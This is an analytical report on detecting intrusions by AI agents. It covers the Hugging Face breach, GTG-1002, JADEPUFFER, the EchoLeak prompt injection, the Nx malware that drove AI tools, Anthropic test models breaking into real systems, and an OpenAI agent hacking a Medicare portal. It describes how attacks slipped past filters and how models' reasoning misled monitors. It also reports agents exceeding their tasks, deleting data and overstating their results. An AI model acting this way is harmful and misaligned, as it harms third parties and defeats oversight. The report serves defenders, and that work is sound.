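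| Policies on the software build system | Attempts to get at more credentials through a code change | The change never became part of a release |

Controls that closed one route mostly delayed the agents, because they had time to try others. Limits on what an account could do worked better, but only until the agents found a more powerful account.

Even without those limits, the damage in the cloud might have been small. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which tests whether a request would succeed without carrying it out. A dry run still sends a request to the cloud provider, so a defender could look for a burst of them in the control-plane log.

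### The alert that did not wake anyone

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model of its own. Its security system collects signals from several layers, including sensors on running programs and the central log system. A model triages them, separating signals worth a person's attention from everyday noise. In its July 16 disclosure, the company says that correlating these signals revealed the compromise.

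ZenML and Hatagale both report that the system then connected the signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but rated the alert too low and did not page the on-call staff. noze's explanation, that nothing had connected the signals, conflicts with Hugging Face's own disclosure.

Hugging Face's disclosure, published on Thursday, July 16, gives no time for the first alert, so it doesn't show how long the delay lasted. The agents probably had most of the weekend before staff intervened. They got in early on a Saturday, and Hugging Face dates its detection and response to "earlier this week". The last recovered action came on Monday afternoon, after staff had cut network access. Once the security team was involved, it identified the dataset loader as the way in, shut it down and cut internal network access.

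Hatagale calls this an escalation bug rather than a blind spot. That is fair in terms of coverage, but until somebody looked, it had the same practical effect as a missed detection. It also resembles OpenAI's alert of June 27, when a tool flagged real misbehaviour but the response to the alert let it continue.

Hugging Face has changed its paging so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change alone would not have fixed the July failure, because the system had rated the signal's severity too low. According to ZenML, the company has also added critical-severity alerts for certain patterns of behaviour. These may address the rating problem more directly.

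How well the triage works in general is still unknown. The disclosure does not include the number of harmless events the model flagged or earlier attacks it missed. One success on a very noisy intrusion shows the method can work, but a quieter intruder would give the model fewer signals to connect.

### The log on the outside machine

The agents used the customer application on Modal that they had taken over on July 9 as their base for the whole campaign. Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from this machine while fighting the intrusion.

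The published reconstruction depends heavily on those logs. In the passages skybrian quotes, Hugging Face says it reconstructed the attacker's actions from the outside logs, mapped them to shell commands, and then correlated them with its own records. So the list of some 17,600 actions is essentially the attacker's record, which Hugging Face checked and completed using its own logs.

The daily counts give a rough idea of what the company's own logs could not have provided. On July 9 and 10, before any Hugging Face server had returned internal data, the agents carried out 4,914 of the recovered actions:

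(3,779 + 1,135) / 17,613 = 28 percent

Some of these were searches of Hugging Face's public site, but most took place on other companies' systems. The true share is probably higher, because the agents kept using the outside machine after July 10, in part for actions that never reached Hugging Face.

The outside logs also made some of Hugging Face's own data readable. The agents had split, scrambled and compressed much of the material that they stored on public sites. A plain text search for stolen credentials found only about a quarter of them. The agents had carelessly left the key to the scrambling in their logs, and with it the investigators found roughly four times as many. This matters a great deal in practice, because a company that doesn't know about a stolen credential may leave it working. (Hugging Face avoided relying on a complete list by also replacing credentials in clusters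 that the agents had not directly accessed.)

This record contained commands, much like a log of tool calls, but apparently no prompts or reasoning. On July 16, after analysing more than 17,000 events, Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. The company also described the attacker as a single agent system, whereas Wijk and colleagues, who could read the transcripts at OpenAI, counted about 700 agents. OpenAI's record also showed the purpose of the commands, often in the agents' own words.

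The logs may also be incomplete or inaccurate, because the agents had root access to the machine and could have deleted or altered entries. Matching an action to Hugging Face's logs guards against this, but only for actions that reached Hugging Face.

Most victims are unlikely to get such a record. Hugging Face was lucky that the agents worked from a machine someone else owned and that its responders reached the logs before the agents erased them. If an attacker works from a private server, the victim has only its own three layers.

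### Why the investigators needed an open-weight model

Hugging Face used language models to rebuild the timeline, decode the payloads and list the exposed credentials, because there were too many actions for any team to read by hand. This took hours rather than the days Hugging Face would have expected.

The first models Hugging Face tried, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. Their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, which an investigator and an attacker may both have reason to submit. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

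SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test their model on real malicious material before an incident and to have a local alternative ready. This is sensible for any victim of an attack on this scale, because even a complete log is of limited use during an intrusion if nobody can read it in time.

### Elastic's map of the stages to its rules

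After the disclosures, Elastic matched the published stages to detection rules in its own products. Its post lists 52 rules, 22 of which use Kubernetes or cloud logs. The table gives examples. Elastic groups most of the Kubernetes and cloud rules under the use of stolen credentials, so the stages the table gives for them are partly inferred.

| Stage | What the rules look for | Layer |
|---|---|---|
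| Initial Access, Execution | A web server or worker starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder | Host |
| Credential Access | A process collects secrets from environment variables or reads a Kubernetes token | Host |
| Credential Access | An account reads many Kubernetes secrets in quick succession | Control plane |
| Privilege Escalation | Somebody creates a privileged pod, or one with access to sensitive folders on the node | Control plane |
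| Lateral Movement | A cloud credential appears at a new address, or at several addresses | Control plane |
| Lateral Movement | A VPN program may be creating a tunnel | Host |
| Command and Control | A process encodes data and then connects to the network, or contacts a file-sharing service | Host, with network activity |

Elastic's list of tactics for the intrusion doesn't include Exfiltration, although a rule on uploads to hosting services would cover some of it.

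Elastic describes the map in its post as a checklist of rules to switch on, not a replay of Hugging Face's internal data. The company does not claim to cover every variant the agents tried, or harnesses built to evade its rules. It also demonstrated a product that assembles alerts into a single account of an attack, using mock data based on the public reports.

None of the 52 rules therefore counts as a detection of this intrusion. Elastic chose them after reading what the agents had done, and a rule that fits a description may still fail on a real system. The Kubernetes rules need audit logs that a company may not collect. The rules on new processes could not match the theft of the first credentials, which started no new process. Eight rules, including one on AI processes that open sensitive files, concern AI tools by name and are meant for companies that run their own agents. They would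 probably have found nothing at Hugging Face, because the agents' commands ran under a dataset worker and the AI tools were elsewhere.

Hatagale proposes a better test, in which a security team repeats the published actions on a system with its usual sensors and records the number of the first action that triggers each rule. The team would also run ordinary dataset jobs to see whether the same rules raise false alarms. A rule that first triggers at action 11,000 might be accurate but of little use. SecureLayer7 sells attack simulations, so it has an interest in such tests, but this one would measure directly what readers can only infer from Elastic's map.

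### Telling an agent from a human intruder

Five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system was behind the intrusion. Elastic lists the signs the responders noticed. The other explanations in the table are inferences.

| Sign | Why an agent might produce it | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already succeeded | Several agents work in parallel, or one loses its context | A script with automatic retries |
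| A skilled step followed by a malformed or pointless command | The model makes an error that it would not have made earlier | A tired person, or a novice with good tools |
| A very inefficient route to the goal | The model pursues a narrow task at any cost | An intruder whose goal the defender has misunderstood |
| References to a benchmark in searches and commands | The agent's task leaks into its actions | Few, but most attackers' agents are not taking a test |
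| Large amounts of invented or incoherent input | The model hallucinates | Automated testing with random input |
| Encryption keys and other evidence left behind | The model neglects to cover its tracks | Ordinary carelessness |

Elastic advises using these signs as context for other alerts, not as rules that block activity on their own, and the evidence supports that caution. The responders' conclusion was correct, but this is one case, and nobody has checked how often the same signs occur in intrusions by people. The most specific sign, the references to a benchmark, existed only because the agents were taking one. Signs that come from errors may also become rarer as models improve.

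Hatagale suggests another sign, activity too fast for a human to sustain. On July 11, the agents averaged more than five recovered actions a minute for 24 hours. A person could not do that, but an ordinary script could easily exceed that rate. The agents also worked from many short-lived environments, so a defender who measured the rate separately for each address or account might not have seen anything unusual.

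## Attacks that outsiders ran with AI agents

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company that had run the agents opened its records to investigators, which criminals and spies don't do. When they attack with a commercial model, the only agent-level monitor on the defenders' side belongs to the model's provider, while the victim has host, network and control-plane records. The accounts of two well-documented attacks each draw on one of these sources. Anthropic described the espionage campaign GTG-1002 from its own logs, and a security company described JADEPUFFER, a database extortion case, from a server the agent had broken into.

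### GTG-1002 in the provider's records

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

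The group's operators built a framework that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools, which the framework connected through MCP.

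| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Very little | Chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued the systems and login methods of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Exploitation | Found flaws, wrote exploit code and checked that it worked | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Credential theft and lateral movement | Extracted credentials and tested them on internal systems | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to sensitive systems |
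| Collection | Queried databases and sorted the results by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Recorded services, credentials and progress | Apparently handed access over to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of its activity. This estimate appears to leave out building the framework. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. The share also depends on the measure. In Anthropic's example of an exploit, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of working time was between 1 and 14 percent.

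### Two weeks to notice, ten days to investigate

Anthropic detects misuse with several automated systems, including YARA rules, which search data for patterns that a security team has defined, and classifiers for hacking requests. One of these systems triggered a human investigation of GTG-1002 within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave this account in written testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

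The group had spread its work over many accounts and hidden where its traffic came from. Graham explained that the pieces often seemed harmless separately. Brown and colleagues later found the same weakness in their tests. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, so a shorter campaign might have escaped notice.

The investigation took another ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts could therefore have stayed active for up to 24 days after the first attack.

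Two weeks is a long time compared with the attacks themselves. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw and two to six hours to extract a database, or at most ten hours for both. A whole intrusion takes longer, since the agent also has to move through the network and wait for approvals. A provider that takes two weeks can still cut a campaign short, but it will often be too late to protect the first victims.

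Anthropic's report doesn't say whether any victim had noticed the intruders before Anthropic got in touch, so the case doesn't show how well the victims' own sensors worked.

The targets did not see Claude plan the attack or write code, because that took place in Anthropic's systems. But Claude also scanned the targets' systems and tested exploits against them. That traffic had to reach the targets, so their network and application logs could have contained it, whether or not anyone recognised it. Lee is therefore only partly right to argue, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, that the targets never saw the reconnaissance, vulnerability research and exploit development because these took place in Anthropic's systems.

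### The dispute over indicators

Critics complained that the report gave defenders little they could use. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as network addresses and file hashes that defenders can search for in logs. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that detections for them already existed. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also objected to the lack of indicators. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted more detail on prompts, code and failures.

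Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Organisations without such an agreement could not search their own logs for the group, and would hear from Anthropic only if Claude's records showed that they were affected. Their existing host and network rules still had a fair chance of detecting the tools because, as Beaumont pointed out, the techniques were familiar.

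In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) added technical detail, reporting that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a Linux version made for security testing, and used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics. The techniques include remote login over SSH and the exploitation of remote services. The article doesn't present these details as a reply to the critics. Security teams can use the list of techniques to choose detection rules, but it doesn't give them addresses to search for.

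### How providers found other attackers

GTG-1002 was unusual in using Claude throughout the attack. Guru and colleagues studied the 832 banned accounts described earlier, which Anthropic had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Of these, 69 percent had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, but only 54 (6.5 percent) had used it for lateral movement. This fits the prediction that a provider's records are most useful for observing how an attack is prepared. Since Anthropic selected the accounts, we can't tell from these figures how much lateral movement a provider misses.

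Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It lists network addresses or domains for several groups, which the GTG-1002 report did not. It describes what the attackers in the hacking cases did with Claude, but not what first drew attention to their accounts. In one of the propaganda cases, the investigation began with a tip from an outside research group.

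Some of the attackers disguised their activity as that of other Anthropic customers. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a model. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The campaign gained internal access to at least 14 of its 42 targets. In such a case, the provider still has the prompts, but the account details lead to the owner of a stolen key instead of the attacker.

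### JADEPUFFER from a compromised server

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports an attack that the cloud security company Sysdig observed from the target's side. The attacker broke into a server running Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. It used a known flaw in Langflow that lets anyone run Python code on the server without logging in. The attacker then used this server to attack a second one, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a system that stores settings for other programs.

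Sysdig's main evidence was the code that the attacker sent to Langflow in more than 600 separate payloads. The Langflow server was probably a decoy. Clark doesn't call it one, but he mentions a "jail", captured artifacts and text planted for the attacker to read. The server was also still vulnerable when the attacker returned in July 2026, after Sysdig had published its report on the first attack. An ordinary company would probably have had a less complete record of the attack, because few companies store and decode the full content of every request.

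On the Langflow server, the payloads searched for cloud credentials, AI service keys and cryptocurrency wallets. They copied Langflow's own database, scanned internal addresses and accessed a storage service with its default password. They also installed a scheduled job that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

Sysdig saw the attack on the second server only through the payloads on the first. The attacker logged in to the database as its most powerful user, with a password whose origin Clark could not determine, and created an administrator account in Nacos. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and finally deleted whole databases. The code printed the encryption key once without saving or sending it anywhere, so Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the data even by paying.

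The evidence that an AI agent ran the attack comes from the attacker's behaviour. When a login with the new Nacos account failed, the attacker had a working fix 31 seconds later. Comments in the code explained the purpose of each step, and the attacker acted on the planted text in a way that required understanding it. A person pasting in code from a chatbot could explain the comments, but is unlikely to have corrected so many payloads so quickly. Clark had no access to the attacker's prompts and does not name a model. The security company ZeroFox describes JADEPUFFER as an attack on a single unnamed victim and considers payloads from autonomous agents unreliable for now.

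Sysdig could read the intent behind the attack in the comments, which victims can seldom do. One comment identified the databases most worth deleting. According to the same comment, the attacker had already backed up the data to an outside address, but Clark found no evidence of that. Such comments can be wrong, and an attacker could tell the model to leave them out.

### The two views, stage by stage

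The table compares the kinds of published evidence from each side. It doesn't show how completely each side recorded the same actions, because the two attacks were different.

| Stage | Provider's view of GTG-1002 | Sysdig's view of JADEPUFFER |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scans of many targets in parallel | No account of anything before the break-in |
| Resource Development | Claude writing exploit code | Finished payloads as they arrived |
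| Initial Access | The exploit and the response that confirmed it | The request that exploited Langflow; for the database, a login with a password of unknown origin |
| Credential Access | Extraction and testing of credentials, with some false claims of success | Searches for keys and use of default passwords |
| Discovery | Maps of internal networks | Scans from the Langflow server |
| Lateral Movement | Stolen credentials tried on internal systems | Commands sent on to the database server |
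| Persistence | Creation of a backdoor account | The scheduled job and the new Nacos administrator |
| Command and Control | Tool servers that passed on Claude's commands | Regular contact with the attacker's server |
| Collection, Exfiltration | Queries, sorting of data and the operators' approval | Copying of Langflow's database; an unconfirmed claim of data theft |
| Impact | None reported | Encrypted settings and deleted databases |

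Anthropic could follow one group across about 30 targets, which no single victim could do. It was less certain about the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. A provider can check some of these claims against the tool output that the harness sends back to the model. But Anthropic sees only the use of Claude, so once the operators passed their access to another team, its records would not show what that team did unless the team also used Claude.

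Sysdig, by contrast, knew what the code did on the Langflow server but not what instructions the agent had received. A provider's log might have shown where the database password came from. The database server's network records would have been better evidence of whether data had left. Sysdig published the attacker's addresses and contact email, which can be as useful to a provider searching its records as to other potential victims.

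### When the attacker runs the model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for others to download. If an attacker runs one on their own machines, no provider receives the prompts, and nobody can ban the account. (An attacker who rents such a model from a hosting company may still leave a record there.)

In testimony published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham argued that Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because the group had to use an American company's systems. If China's models caught up, he warned, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." He was arguing for limits on chip exports, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His warning applies to AI providers, since victims would still have their own sensors. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in the group's place she would probably have built something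 in-house, and suggested that the group wanted to be noticed. Neither cited a confirmed attack that used a privately run model, so the consequences have to be inferred from what each layer records.

Defenders would lose the most visibility at the Resource Development stage if attackers used private models. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that had Claude search the software of network appliances for unknown flaws and test exploits on lab copies. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic had a record of this work, but companies that used the appliances would not have had one. If the group had used a private model, the first trace outside the group might have been an attack that used one of the flaws.

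After the break-in, where the model runs matters much less to the victim. Sysdig never learned which model JADEPUFFER used, and its records would have looked much the same if the model had run on the attacker's own computer. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the attacker's return and gives further evidence of what ordinary controls could detect. This time the attacker brought ransomware designed to encrypt AI models and training data. Langflow was running in a container, so the agent wrote scripts that used Docker, the software managing the containers, to reach the host machine.

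The table matches actions from both attacks to the controls that would have to detect or stop them. It draws on Clark's advice, but the weaknesses are partly inferred.

| Stage | Action | Control | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access, Execution | Langflow runs the attacker's code | Host sensor that reports unexpected programs | Code that stays inside Langflow starts no new program |
| Credential Access | The code searches for keys | Host sensor; identity system that flags a key used from a new place | Reading settings already in memory leaves little trace |
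| Persistence | A scheduled job contacts an outside server | Host sensor | It would miss the new Nacos account, which exists only in the database |
| Privilege Escalation | Langflow asks Docker for a container with full access to the machine | Host sensor or Docker's log | The response has to come within minutes |
| Lateral Movement | The attacker logs in to the database | Network rule that limits who can connect; login records | The password was valid |
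| Command and Control | The server contacts the attacker | Outbound allowlist | An attacker can use an approved website |
| Impact | The attacker encrypts data | Host sensor for files; audit log for databases | The alert comes after the damage has begun |

The two attacks needed different controls at the Impact stage. The first used MySQL's encryption function, so a host sensor would mainly have recorded the database program writing to its own files. The ransomware in the second attack changed files directly, which a host sensor can record. Clark found that this ransomware had no network functions, so a network control could have stopped the attacker from downloading it but could not have detected it once it was running.

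Host sensors that look for known malicious files would be a weak replacement for the missing layer. Common threat-intelligence tools did not recognise the ransomware when Sysdig analysed it. In Anthropic's report, a Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. An attacker with a private model could do the same without a provider to interrupt it. Rules based on behaviour are harder to evade this way, because the ransomware has to encrypt files whatever its code looks like.

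Decoys also remain useful because they don't require access to the attacker's model. The JADEPUFFER agent responded to Sysdig's planted text in sessions weeks apart.

Without a provider that might intervene, the speed of the victim's response matters even more. In the second attack, the agent wrote its first script for controlling Docker at 12:07:01 and the version that launched the ransomware at 12:12:28. An alert on the first script would have given on-call staff less than five and a half minutes, too little for most to read it and act. So the host control would have to block the request automatically. Blocking it should rarely disrupt legitimate work here because Langflow, as Clark notes, has no legitimate reason to create containers.

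## Agents that were hijacked or broke into systems by mistake

In GTG-1002 and JADEPUFFER, the attackers used their own agents. An organisation's own agent can also take part in an intrusion, because an attacker hijacks it or because it strays from its task. Useful questions about each case are which stages occurred, which layer held evidence, who noticed first, and which control would have stopped the intrusion.

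### EchoLeak: theft through an assistant's answer

Researchers at the security company Aim Security developed EchoLeak to demonstrate an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. The attack has no known victims. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it in four steps.

1. The attacker sends the employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions lets it through.
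2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains confidential data. Copilot's output filter removes ordinary outside links but misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved addresses, so the image address points to an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other sites. This service passes the data to the attacker's server.

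The employee doesn't have to click anything. The email also tells Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would see at most a broken image.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). There was no victim, so there are no victim's logs, and what each layer would have recorded must be inferred from how the attack works.

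### Nx: malware that started AI tools

Developers install Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, from the public registry npm. On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx. Strumpflohner (2025) gives the Nx team's account in *S1ngularity*, and Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, analyses the malicious code in *s1ngularity*.

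The malicious package contained a script that ran as soon as npm installed the package. The script collected the developer's GitHub and npm tokens and looked for three AI command-line tools: Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran any it found, with their permission prompts switched off, and had them search the disk for sensitive files and list the locations. It then uploaded what it had gathered to a new public repository in the developer's GitHub account. It also added a shutdown command to the terminal's startup files.

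This hijacking was unusual because the attacker's text reached the agents as the user's prompt instead of in a document. A monitor that checks whether an agent's actions match the user's request would have detected no mismatch.

The AI tools added little to the theft. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a study by the security company Wiz, found that about half of the victims had at least one of the tools, and that the AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. GitGuardian, another security company, found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems had produced the requested list.

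The files that the AI tools found contained fewer than 100 of the more than 2,000 valid secrets in the leak. The script itself must have collected most of the rest, so even a perfect agent-level monitor would have missed most of the theft.

The table answers the four questions for both cases. The stages are the closest matches in ATT&CK.

| | EchoLeak | Nx |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Initial Access, Collection, Exfiltration | Initial Access, Execution, Discovery, Credential Access, Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |
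| Layer with the best evidence | Agent-level: the retrieved email and Copilot's answer | Host: the programs that the install script started |
| First to notice | Aim Security, which designed the attack | An Nx user, just under two hours after the first malicious release |
| Control that would have stopped it | A filter that removes all outside images from answers | A rule against installing packages without proof of origin, or a waiting period for new releases |

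The malicious Nx versions lacked signed provenance, a record of where a package was built, but npm installs packages without it. Waiting two days before installing new versions would also have been enough to avoid the malicious ones, since npm removed those of the main package about four hours after the first release. StepSecurity sells this waiting period as a product.

Most of the affected companies seem not to have noticed the theft. Wiz contacted more than 50 major victims, and the vast majority said its message was the first sign they had. One reason is that the stolen data often went to developers' personal GitHub accounts, which the companies' GitHub logs don't cover.

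### Why the two attacks need different sensors

EchoLeak didn't start a new process on any machine. Copilot ran on Microsoft's servers, and the employee's computer only loaded an image, as it routinely does. A network control would have recorded an encrypted connection to a Teams address, which a company that uses Teams can hardly block. The last step, from Microsoft's service to the attacker, happened outside the company's network.

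The content was much more revealing. An outside email contained instructions about confidential files, and Copilot's answer included an image address containing those files' contents. Two stages of the promptware kill chain, initial access and action on the objective, were therefore visible as text. Microsoft already had filters at both points, but they failed to recognize the attack, a problem that better content checks could fix. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking text from outside senders as untrusted, limiting what Copilot may retrieve alongside it, and filtering answers more strictly.

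These controls mostly belong to the company that hosts the assistant. In ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the stolen data left directly from the provider's systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the customer's browser and machines might then hold no trace of the theft.

The malicious Nx package uploaded stolen data to GitHub, which developers use all day, and most of the theft never passed through an agent. But the package set off a distinctive chain of processes. `npm install` started a script, which started `gh auth token`, a command that prints the user's GitHub token. When StepSecurity ran the package under its own host sensor, the sensor recorded this chain and flagged the connections to GitHub as abnormal for an installation.

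StepSecurity ran this test on an automated build server after the attack had become public. GitGuardian found that 85 percent of the infected systems ran macOS, so many were probably developers' own computers, where programs behave less predictably. A rule for such computers could flag any package installer that starts an AI tool with its permission checks turned off. This should be rare in ordinary work, though nobody has published a false-alarm rate for such a rule. Elastic's rule on AI tools that open credential files might have missed the attack, because the agents only had to list the files and the script could read them.

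### Four break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests

Nobody hijacked the agents in the remaining cases. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden string. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes what Claude did in each incident, and the stages in the table are again inferred from those actions.

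| Model | What it did to real systems | Main stages | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Found a password on another party's machine, became its administrator and changed settings to make access easier | Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Persistence | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and downloaded user data; in one run, deleted a user account | Initial Access, Collection, Impact | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
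| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and used credentials stolen through it to enter a security vendor's database | Resource Development, Initial Access, Credential Access | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | Reconnaissance, Initial Access | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

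No monitor raised an alert during any of these runs. Anthropic found the first three only because OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion led it to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the search of 141,006 runs began on July 23 and found all three by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on July 27.

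That search missed some runs that also had internet access, including the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

From what has been reported, the victims' own controls worked poorly. By July 30, Anthropic had made contact with two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic doesn't say whether the victim of the January incident had noticed anything.

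PyPI's automated security system, the only outside control known to have reacted, removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials while doing so, and Mythos 5 used them to get in.

A network block on outbound connections would have been the simplest way to prevent all four incidents. The exercises didn't need the internet, so the block could have refused every connection without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

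The model's repeated failed attempts to stop were also a warning sign in the Opus 4.6 run, and detecting them required almost no judgement. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. An alert on these attempts could have brought in a human before the model started looking for other machines.

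### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. Each percentage is the share of the model's activity that a monitor flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for hacking requests | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
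| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor that reads reasoning | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident; no percentage given |

The classifiers' results are little evidence of whether they can detect a model straying from its assigned task, because they flagged the assigned hacking itself, including many turns before the models had reached the internet. OpenAI's classifiers also flagged assigned hacking on ExploitGym. Auto mode is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, which may be why it allowed most of what the internal model did.

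The offline monitor, which checks transcripts after the event, classified the attack as harmless because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, tool calls and tool outputs, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 to about 50 percent.

With the internal research model, reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged that incident only because the model had realised it was causing harm and had written this in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or outputs. A team could therefore run such a monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run flags something. This would probably catch more incidents but also raise more false alarms.

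Further tests suggest that the evidence was clear enough for a monitor to use. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 percent of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs for about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic had relied on this reasoning in July when it reported that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

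Anthropic also reports that its newest monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch these behaviours reliably. But Anthropic built them in response to the incidents, so this test has the same hindsight problem as OpenAI's tests on the Hugging Face transcripts.

### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 had been assigned to research medical spending, not to hack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and messages released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

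A flaw in the portal let anyone send commands to the server through its public reporting page without logging in. The agent used it to read parts of program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file. In ATT&CK's terms, these steps cover Initial Access, Execution and Discovery. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or kept its access. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said much the same, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). Three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to the headline of *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

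| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The team confirms the flaw | 88 |

OpenAI found the break-in during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and told Services Australia four weeks later. Nothing in this timeline suggests that the agency had noticed the break-in on its own. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised the company's response. OpenAI later conceded that its initial responses "fell short", according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026).

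The delay can also limit what a victim finds out. The portal's web server should have logged the agent's requests, and a host sensor might have recorded the commands, but these records help only if the agency still has them 83 days later.

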